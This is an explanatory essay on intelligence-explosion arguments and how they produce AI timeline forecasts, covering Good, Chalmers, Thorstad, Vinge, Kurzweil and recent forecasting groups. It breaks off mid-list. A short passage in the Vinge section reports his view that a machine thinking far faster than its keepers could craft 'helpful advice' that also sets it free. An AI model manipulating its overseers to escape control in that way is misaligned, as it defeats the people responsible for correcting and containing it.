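# Narratives of an intelligence explosion and how they frame timelines of AI progress

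## What an intelligence explosion is and how it produces a date

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better successors, at an increasing pace, until machines far surpass people. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Since then, essays, books and forecasts have used it to describe how the AI research of their day would lead to a transformed world, and usually to estimate when.

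Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though authors set the threshold at different levels. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, sets a high one, defining AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and authors call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts.

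Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is only one possible result. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term RSI even when people still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. In that broad sense, RSI has already begun, since AI companies use AI to write the code for new AI.

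### Trend, threshold, feedback, future

Most of these narratives follow the same plot. They start from a trend in current AI work and set a threshold, an ability or discovery after which progress drives further progress. This feedback leads to a transformed future.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) contains all of this. The trend it uses is in software. Eth and Davidson estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given AI performance about every six months. Their threshold is AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that had just trained such a system could run a huge number of copies. Eth and Davidson expect these copies to produce as much as millions of top researchers. The copies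 would improve the software, which would let the same chips run more and better copies, which would then improve the software further. This could lead to dramatically more advanced AI within months, even without additional chips.

The threshold makes it possible to estimate a date. Nobody can chart progress all the way from today's AI to superintelligence, because there is no superintelligence to measure. But a forecaster who accepts the feedback process only has to extend the trend to the threshold and add a short takeoff.

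In its August 2026 update, for example, the AI Futures Project estimated when AI would reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The simplest method uses three guesses by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. He guessed that AI currently makes programmers at these companies twice as fast, an "uplift" of 2, that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028.

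The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are uncertain. The evidence Kokotajlo weighed for his starting value included a study by the evaluation organisation METR and a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic. The study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was biased downward, while the survey answers averaged 4. The same calculation gives the spring of 2029 with a starting value of 1.2 and the autumn of 2027 with a starting value of 4.

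If takeoff is fast, the time between the threshold and superintelligence adds little to the forecast date. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, work through the figures in "AI 2027", the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that scenario, an AI that outclasses every human AI researcher arrives eight months after a superhuman coder, and superintelligence in every field follows five months later. On those figures, superintelligence arrives about a year after the threshold, so a dispute about when the world changes becomes one about when AI can code at a superhuman level. If takeoff took twenty years, the threshold date would be of little use for predicting when the world would be transformed.

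### Why everything depends on the doubling time

Suppose that every doubling of AI ability takes 12 months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, then take ten years. Now suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the second takes 6 months, the third 3 and the fourth 1.5. The tenth doubling takes about 17 hours, and the total time approaches 24 months but never passes it, however many doublings there are.

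Ord traces the argument for this halving to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. Once computers double in speed, the digital researchers running on them think twice as fast, so they need half the time for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and the infinite series of doublings is finished within four years. Mathematicians call such a point, where a quantity in a model becomes infinite, a singularity. Futurists use the word more loosely, for the point where accelerating technology makes the future unrecognizable.

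Feedback alone does not guarantee that doubling times shrink. Eth and Davidson show why with a toy model in which a fixed stock of chips runs AI researchers who each write one paper a month. Enough papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last, and whether doubling times shrink depends on how many more. The totals in the last column of this table follow from their numbers.

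| Case | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18, … | 2, 3, 4.5, … | about 19 years |
| Steady growth | 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 2, 2, … | 20 months |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5, … | 2, 1.5, 1.1, … | about 7.5 months |

In all three cases, AI improves AI and the first doubling takes two months, so an observer who saw only those two months could not tell the cases apart.

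The middle row is exponential growth in the strict sense, meaning that the doubling time is constant. In everyday usage, even specialists apply the term more loosely. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave the researchers they interviewed a definition in which each round of improvement is faster than the last and the result is "exponential growth". If the rounds get faster and the gains per round don't shrink, growth is faster than exponential.

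Davidson and Houlden put the chance at about 60% that progress would keep accelerating, at least for a while, after AI took over AI research, though they call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Some newer evidence comes from inside the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the change. That is a real shortening of the doubling time, but an explosion needs a long run of them. Ramez Naam counters in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks than the well-known extrapolations imply, and that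 the gap is widening.

Ability also has no agreed unit, so a claim that AI is doubling ever faster means little without a stated measure. Ord's example is chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Each trip around the loop also takes some minimum time, whether to train a model or to build a chip factory, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could push that time arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle into a steady but much faster exponential, and finally level off. He doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to become literally infinite. People disagree about how much will happen before growth slows.

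### The ordinary rules of technological progress

Past technologies have mostly slowed down with age, and an author who forecasts an explosion has to explain why AI would be different.

The most familiar pattern is diminishing returns, in which people find the easy improvements first and each later gain takes more effort. The chip industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, only by using ever more labour and capital. Eth and Davidson accept this pattern, and even in the row of their table that shows an explosion, each doubling is harder than the one before. They claim that the workforce could grow faster than the difficulty, which human workforces seldom manage for long.

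Growth can also follow an S-curve, starting slowly, accelerating and then flattening out near a limit. Airliners roughly tripled their cruising speed between the mid-1930s and the late 1950s, and today's fly no faster. The lower half of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so it is hard to tell from a trend line when growth will slow. People who expect an explosion generally accept that AI has a limit but think it is very high. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more efficient after the threshold, and they admit that this range is mostly guesswork.

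Bottlenecks are steps that hold up all the others. If programming takes half the time of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. In AI research the obvious candidates are training runs, which can last months, and the computing power needed for experiments. Computing power came up as a possible constraint in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, and data in 5. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments cheaper in the past, so the bottleneck might ease as AI improves. Even so, when the AI Futures Project began to simulate the time needed to retrain models, its forecast takeoff became somewhat slower.

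Slow adoption is the gap between an invention and its general use. American farmers could buy petrol tractors in the first decade of the twentieth century, yet tractors did not outnumber horses and mules on American farms until the 1950s. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, makes the same point about AI, saying that the enormous inertia of the real world will delay any complete change in society. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed his remarks from The Guardian in January 2026, in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. This rule affects a different part of the story from the other three. A feedback loop inside an AI company can run before farmers, hospitals or courts adopt anything, but the transformed future at the end of the story mostly depends on adoption, unless superintelligence finds a way around them.

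### Whether, when and how fast

People arguing about an intelligence explosion often conflate three questions: whether one is possible, when it would start, and how fast it would go. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. But 16 transcripts include technical doubts about explosive growth, and those who could picture an explosion disagreed widely about its date and speed. Researchers at the leading companies tended to see a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The sample is a weak guide to the profession as a whole, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of those 25 came through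 personal contacts and recommendations.

One forecaster can lean in opposite directions on two of the questions. In January 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thought the group's model put the Automated Coder about a year and a half too early, but also made takeoff too slow because it left out automated work on hardware and automation in the wider economy. The second correction outweighed the first, so his date for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's.

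Progress could be fast even without an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson describe a fizzle in which the first doubling after the threshold takes one month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. AI would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Ord adds that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year. Davidson and Houlden forecast a speed between what sceptics expect and the takeoff of days or weeks that some writers have imagined. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

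### Median and mode

A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone is best expressed as a spread of probabilities over many years, which can be summarized as a single date in more than one way. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the most likely date.

The mode and median of an AI forecast can be years apart. A forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spread the remaining 47% thinly over later decades and "never". The mode is then 2027, but the median is 2030, the year the cumulative probability passes 50%. AI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape because a milestone can be delayed by decades but cannot arrive before today.

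"AI 2027" shows what goes wrong when readers confuse the most likely year (the mode) with the median. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2027, which its authors considered roughly the most likely year. Their median dates for AGI were already later when it was published: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. After the group released a new model at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* compared 2027, the old most likely year for automated coding, with the new model's estimate of the 2030s, and gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that such articles had compared an old mode with the output of a model run on median settings. It added that the settings were Lifland's, though the articles presented the result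 as Kokotajlo's view.

The forecasts had moved later. On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had gone from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Within months the forecasts were moving earlier again. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

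A forecast date can also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat the date. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The project had not made this condition clear before, though some of its forecasters had been assuming it all along.

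## I. J. Good's 1965 essay on the ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In 1965 he published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay based on two conference talks. Its first sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Most of the essay is about memory, meaning and the brain, and the argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph.

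### The argument

Written out in steps, Good's reasoning is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine could do the same, and so could each of its successors.
5. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.
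6. Therefore the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher David Chalmers explains in *The Singularity* (2010) why the machine could improve on itself. People built it, so it is one of the machines people can design. A better designer than any person could improve on the best of those machines, and therefore on itself. Good left the repetition in step 4 implicit, and he did not specify in his paragraph how large each improvement would be or how long it would take.

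Good set a very high threshold for ultraintelligence, but he thought that getting there from human-level intelligence would be cheap. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he didn't explain how he arrived at that estimate.

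Good expected a break with ordinary technological progress because each new machine in his sequence would be a better designer than the last, whereas aircraft had improved without their designers becoming much cleverer. In an earlier book chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined medicine making giant strides every month.

Later writers often drop Good's condition that the machine be docile. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains about this in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Chalmers stops quoting the passage just before the condition, but the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept it when he took up Good's argument in *Technological Singularity*. Good meant the condition seriously, since he thought the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of the economist John Maynard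 Keynes's value to the world, but was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative.

### The machine Good had in mind

Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, and thought their components would become about a million times faster than neurons. But the human cortex has around five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and many neurons work at once. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating together in an artificial neural network. He suggested connecting the artificial neurons by giving each one a tiny radio. Two neurons on the same frequency would be connected, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning.

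The network also had to handle meaning, so Good adapted a theory of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a concept corresponds to an "assembly", a large group of neurons that fire together. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that stay active after an assembly stops firing and help determine which assembly fires next. In this theory, the meaning of a statement to a listener is roughly the set of subassemblies it leaves active, and therefore its effect on what the listener thinks next.

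Good was interested in meaning partly because storing it could reduce the number of links a machine needed. If people can word every idea in a hundred ways, a machine that stored wordings would need 10,000 links to connect two ideas, while a machine that stored meanings would need one. He believed that a neural network could learn meanings through reward and punishment, much as a child does, so its builders would not have to solve every problem of semantics first.

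The research behind these ideas was at a very early stage. Good had assessed the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's simple learning network, in a lecture at IBM published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). The Perceptron could apparently tell shapes in the left half of its field of view from shapes in the right half, and it was rumoured to tell squares from circles. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about it, but Good supported the work anyway. He turned out to be right about the general design, although the radios were never needed. Today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks that run on highly parallel chips, learn partly by reinforcement and are fluent in ordinary language.

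### The forecast and Good's change of mind

In the essay's conclusions, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which puts his median estimate no later than 2000. He described the conclusions as mainly his own opinions and gave no calculation for the date. He cited the speed of future electronics, the size of the brain and the prospect of funding. He thought that by about 1980, people and computers working closely together would achieve enough to attract large grants.

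Good's earlier guesses had been bolder. In 1959 he estimated that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until between about 1972 and 1989. This estimate assumed success within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth".

All of these dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and as of December 2026 no machine far surpasses the best people at everything. One miss does not refute a forecast of "more probable than not", but the forecast was off by at least a quarter of a century. Even the hardware came late, since commercial processors did not reach a billion cycles a second until 2000. These errors in timing do not count against Good's argument, which is about what would happen once the machine existed.

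Another of Good's predictions from 1959 has held up poorly. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", so the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many superb ones. AI became useful to ordinary people, and grew into a large business, while still well short of that size.

Good had already written in 1959 that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers, and he still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. In a 1998 biographical note for a computing award, he wrote that he suspected "survival" in the first sentence of the 1965 essay should be "extinction".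 Barrat, who got the note from Good's former assistant, reports that nobody read it out at the ceremony.

Good's reason was international competition, which he thought would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. In 1962 he had instead predicted that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, which might even lead to world government.

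### Chalmers's reconstruction

Good's definition makes the first machine far superior to people before the explosion has even started. Chalmers separates the stages. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
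2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition that nothing, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities to build others. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers almost entirely abandons Good's date. In 2010 he estimated a somewhat better than even chance of human-level AI before 2100, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, so he put little trust in forecasts that extrapolate from hardware speed.

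The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every generation still improves on the last, as Good said it would, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

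Chalmers accepts that the thesis might fail and tries to rely on a weaker version. It only has to hold for some type of system that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. It could also be about an ability other than intelligence. If better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still, programming ability could explode, and other abilities would follow to the extent that they depend on it. He thinks this is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

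### Thorstad's objections and the replies to them

David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines might reach roughly human intelligence but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He begins by arguing that sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Chalmers supported proportionality by arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as the one between Turing and an average person, can be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

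This seems right, and it leaves the proportionality thesis with little direct support. Thorstad's other objections are meant to show that growth would slow down, and the replies to those are better.

He argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad expects the same of AI research whoever does it, because the difficulty lies in the problems. But as in Eth and Davidson's toy model, that need not prevent an explosion if the research effort grows fast enough. Ord sets out the standard model, in which the stock of chips stays constant and *A* is the efficiency of the software:

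growth of *A* per unit of time ∝ *A*^(1 + λ − β)

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much additional researchers contribute when they work in parallel. With a fixed human workforce, the exponent does not depend on λ. If β is 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 and growth is slower than exponential. If the software does the research instead, more efficient software means more researchers. With λ at 0.8, the exponent becomes 1.3 and growth is faster than exponential, even though ideas are getting harder to find at the same rate. The objection is therefore correct that ideas are getting harder to find, but when software does the research, growth is still faster than exponential if λ is larger than β.

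Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times faster. That rules out unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speed-up of AI research would still be dramatic.

It is also uncertain how far growth can continue before it reaches physical limits. Thorstad observes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and that chip factories now cost billions of dollars. He also cites a famous 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion and its growth is slowing, but accelerating growth had already taken it from a few million to three billion by 1960. Ord thinks such models can be accurate over a huge range before they break down. Chalmers thinks human brains are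 unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits of intelligence. Good took a similar view in 1962, when he considered a possible "ceiling" for machines and thought it unlikely.

The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Transistor counts on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. But the same gains can look linear or exponential depending on the scale, as in Ord's chess example. Chalmers concedes that merely switching to a logarithmic measure of intelligence can make his own argument fail. Such performance measures can't show whether an explosion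 is possible, because the relevant quantity is how much better AI gets at improving AI.

### The first-step fallacy

An older objection concerns progress towards human-level AI, before any intelligence explosion. It is that AI researchers commit the "first step fallacy", a name that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had criticised the optimism of AI researchers in the 1960s. The fallacy is to treat an early success as the first step on a continuous path to the goal, when nobody knows that the path leads there. A person who climbs a hill has gained height but is not on the way to reaching the sky. Similarly, AI research may face an obstacle that its early successes did not address.

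Good's 1962 chapter contains a clear example of this fallacy. He wrote that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. This assumes that lizards, babies and Newton lie on a single scale of intelligence, and that spending more moves a machine up it. Dreyfus's main target was AI built from explicit rules and representations, which Good was not relying on, but someone betting on neural networks can commit the same fallacy. The history of the field partly supports the charge. Chalmers, who expects AI to succeed eventually, describes that history as a series of optimistic predictions by the pioneers of each method, followed by disappointment.

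Progress on chess or exams may tell us little about whether AI can take over AI research. The best reply is to measure directly how much of that research AI does and whether the work goes faster as a result. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is a measurement of this kind, and Good had nothing like it in 1965.

Someone persuaded by Dreyfus can answer that the remaining research tasks, such as deciding which problems are worth working on, may differ in kind from those AI has already taken over. That is possible, and we can now test it against evidence. If it is true, AI should keep getting better at the tasks it already does, but research should speed up less and less because people still have to do the rest.

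## Vinge and Kurzweil on the singularity

Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word "singularity" famous, and both put dates on it. Vinge, a science fiction writer who also taught mathematics and computer science, used the growth of computing power to estimate when people would create an intelligence greater than their own. He thought nobody could predict much about the world after that. Kurzweil expected the same growth to continue through that point and far beyond it, so all his dates lie on a single growth curve.

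### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, at least as his friend Stanislaw Ulam remembered him. In *John von Neumann*, a long obituary, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he did not specify which of them said what. He mentioned neither thinking machines nor a date.

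Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to an interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. In a short article for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He said this was already a practical problem for science fiction writers, who could set a story more than a century ahead only by putting a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

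Vinge later said that his idea was not quite von Neumann's. Von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary technology that becomes too advanced to foresee, whereas Vinge's singularity happens because technology creates something smarter than people. Fisher and Severini note in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that in 1983 Vinge thought the technical process that would create it was unpredictable and unimportant.

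### Four routes and a window of 25 years

Ten years later, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
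- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge called the second and third routes intelligence amplification, and thought they would very likely be easier than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He believed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. He also suspected that the internet might bring about the singularity first.

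In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), Vinge called this variety of routes one of the strongest arguments that the singularity would happen. The argument is good if the routes are independent, since four independent routes with a 30% chance each would give a 76% chance that at least one succeeds. But Vinge wrote in 1993 that the first three depended largely on better hardware, and he later added that the fourth did too, indirectly. A long stall in hardware progress would therefore hurt all four.

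Vinge also based his date on hardware progress. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years. To keep his deadline from moving, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no median or most likely year.

He showed no calculation either, but his window is close to an estimate he cited. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in 10 to 40 years (2002 to 2032). One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which would leave computers as much as ten orders of magnitude short. If computing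 power doubles every 18 months, the first gap takes 15 years to close and the second takes 50, so the date could be 2007 or 2042 depending on how much computing a neuron does.

Vinge also expected the software to be difficult to develop, so he thought machines would probably not become self-aware until their hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. He didn't estimate how long this delay would be.

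### Why the old rules would fail, and why nobody could stop it

Vinge described the singularity as "a throwing away of all the previous rules". He drew an analogy with evolution, in which animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can simulate solutions in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from past humans as humans are from other animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years might then come within a century.

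The analogy shows that a new way of solving problems can greatly speed up change, but it doesn't estimate how much faster the next one would be. A fast thinker still has to wait for slow experiments. Vinge himself was unsure about the speed. In comments he added to the essay in 2003, published in *Technological Singularity*, he distinguished a "hard takeoff" lasting a few hundred hours from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. In a soft takeoff, many of the old rules would keep working for a long time.

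Vinge was more certain that the singularity would happen if it could. Even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, he wrote, work would continue because each advance in automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages. A country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first.

He gave similar reasons for doubting that people could control such a machine. A mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the unrestricted version.

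Fisher and Severini regard competition as the new element in Vinge's 1993 argument. They warn that belief in an inevitable race can reinforce itself, since anyone who holds it has a reason to try to win. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees that resisting technology and market forces is politically very difficult, but not that it is impossible. Vinge's argument holds only if at least one competitor is willing and able to continue after the others stop. That is likely for a cheap technology that is easy to hide, and less certain for one that needs enormous data centres. Even if competition guarantees a singularity, restrictions could delay it, so the argument gives better support for the claim that it will happen than for any particular date.

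### Dating an event that nobody can see past

Vinge told *Wired* in 1995 that what lay beyond the singularity was "completely unknowable" (interview archived in Elon University's collection of predictions). In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he wrote that events after it were as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. It seems odd to claim that all our models will fail and also to predict when that will happen.

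Vinge could answer that the date depends only on what happens before the event, so it can be estimated without knowing what comes after. In 2010 he said roughly that we knew no more than before about the world after the singularity, but that the run-up to it should be easier to study. In *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), his argument required exponential growth in hardware to continue only long enough to create our successors.

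This removes the contradiction, but there is no sharp point at which past trends stop applying. AI well short of superhuman can already help design chips and write software, so the old rates of progress may change before the threshold, and a forecast that relies on them could be off by years. Vinge also expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers involved, who might think they were only "tweaking some parameters". Some of his warning signs, such as automation reaching higher-level jobs and ideas spreading faster, would also appear if progress were fast but no singularity followed.

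Vinge claimed that the aftermath of the singularity is unknowable, but he also made some predictions about it. He expected superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows and to copy and merge parts of themselves, and he thought human extinction was possible. Without some knowledge of life after the singularity, people would have no grounds for fearing it or hoping for it.

Vinge described what we would see if the singularity were not coming. In 1993 he wrote that if the sceptics were right, improvements in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s. In 2003 he added that people might never learn to organize powerful hardware into a superhuman mind, which he considered the strongest argument against the singularity. He summed this up in a half-joking law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold improvement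 in computers would then bring the same fixed gain, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear progress.

In his 2007 talk, Vinge imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which the singularity never arrives. Large software projects collapse one after another, demand for better chips disappears because nobody can use them, and in 2040 elderly nerds wander around their retirement homes asking where the singularity is.

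So far, the evidence favours Vinge. In 2003 he recommended watching large software projects and attempts to apply ideas from biology to massively parallel computers. The second fairly describes the neural networks behind today's AI, and demand for the chips that run them has soared. There is less support for his preference for intelligence amplification, since AI has advanced much faster than direct links between brains and computers.

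### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In Kurzweil's view, the feedback that Good expected to begin with the first ultraintelligent machine has been running all along, so his account has no moment when a machine wakes up and everything changes. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology progresses exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next. His contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) gave the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers used computers that worked out many of the details. He added that innovators try to improve things by multiples, not by fixed amounts.

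Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves and eventually slow down. He claims that a new technology takes over when the old one flattens, so that a series of S-curves adds up to an exponential. He calls Moore's law the fifth paradigm of exponential growth in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors.

Suppose, for example, that each technology makes computers 100 times more powerful over twenty years and then stalls. If a successor is always ready, five technologies in a row make computers ten billion times more powerful in a century. If every successor arrives ten years late, the gain over the century is only ten million. The long-run trend therefore depends on when replacements arrive, which can't be inferred from the S-curves. Five successful paradigms are some evidence that a sixth will come, but not that it will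 be ready when the fifth stalls.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raises a different doubt in *The Singularity Is Far*. He grants that Kurzweil knows exponential growth must end, but objects to the assumption that it will continue almost undisturbed until it reaches physical limits. Aaronson sees human progress as a few fragile victories that malice, stupidity and greed could undo. Vinge allowed for this possibility by calling the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome.

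Fisher and Severini describe how Kurzweil traces his law from the Big Bang through the first chemical structures, life and brains to human technology, and calls the singularity our "destiny". When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Many critics have accused him of religious thinking.

Another problem with the cosmic version of the law is how Kurzweil selects the data for his charts, as Hutter warns, citing the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. A list of history's great milestones is likely to include more events from recent times than from ancient ones, because we know and care more about the recent past. The gaps between milestones will then shrink towards the present even if nothing has accelerated. The data for the computing trend are more reliable, because anyone can measure how many calculations a dollar buys.

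### How Kurzweil got 2029 and 2045

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's prediction that AI will match people at everything they can do by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, an event he calls the Singularity.

The billion comes from a calculation in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*:

1. A human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, so roughly ten billion people perform 10^26.
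2. If the trend in computing continues, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s.
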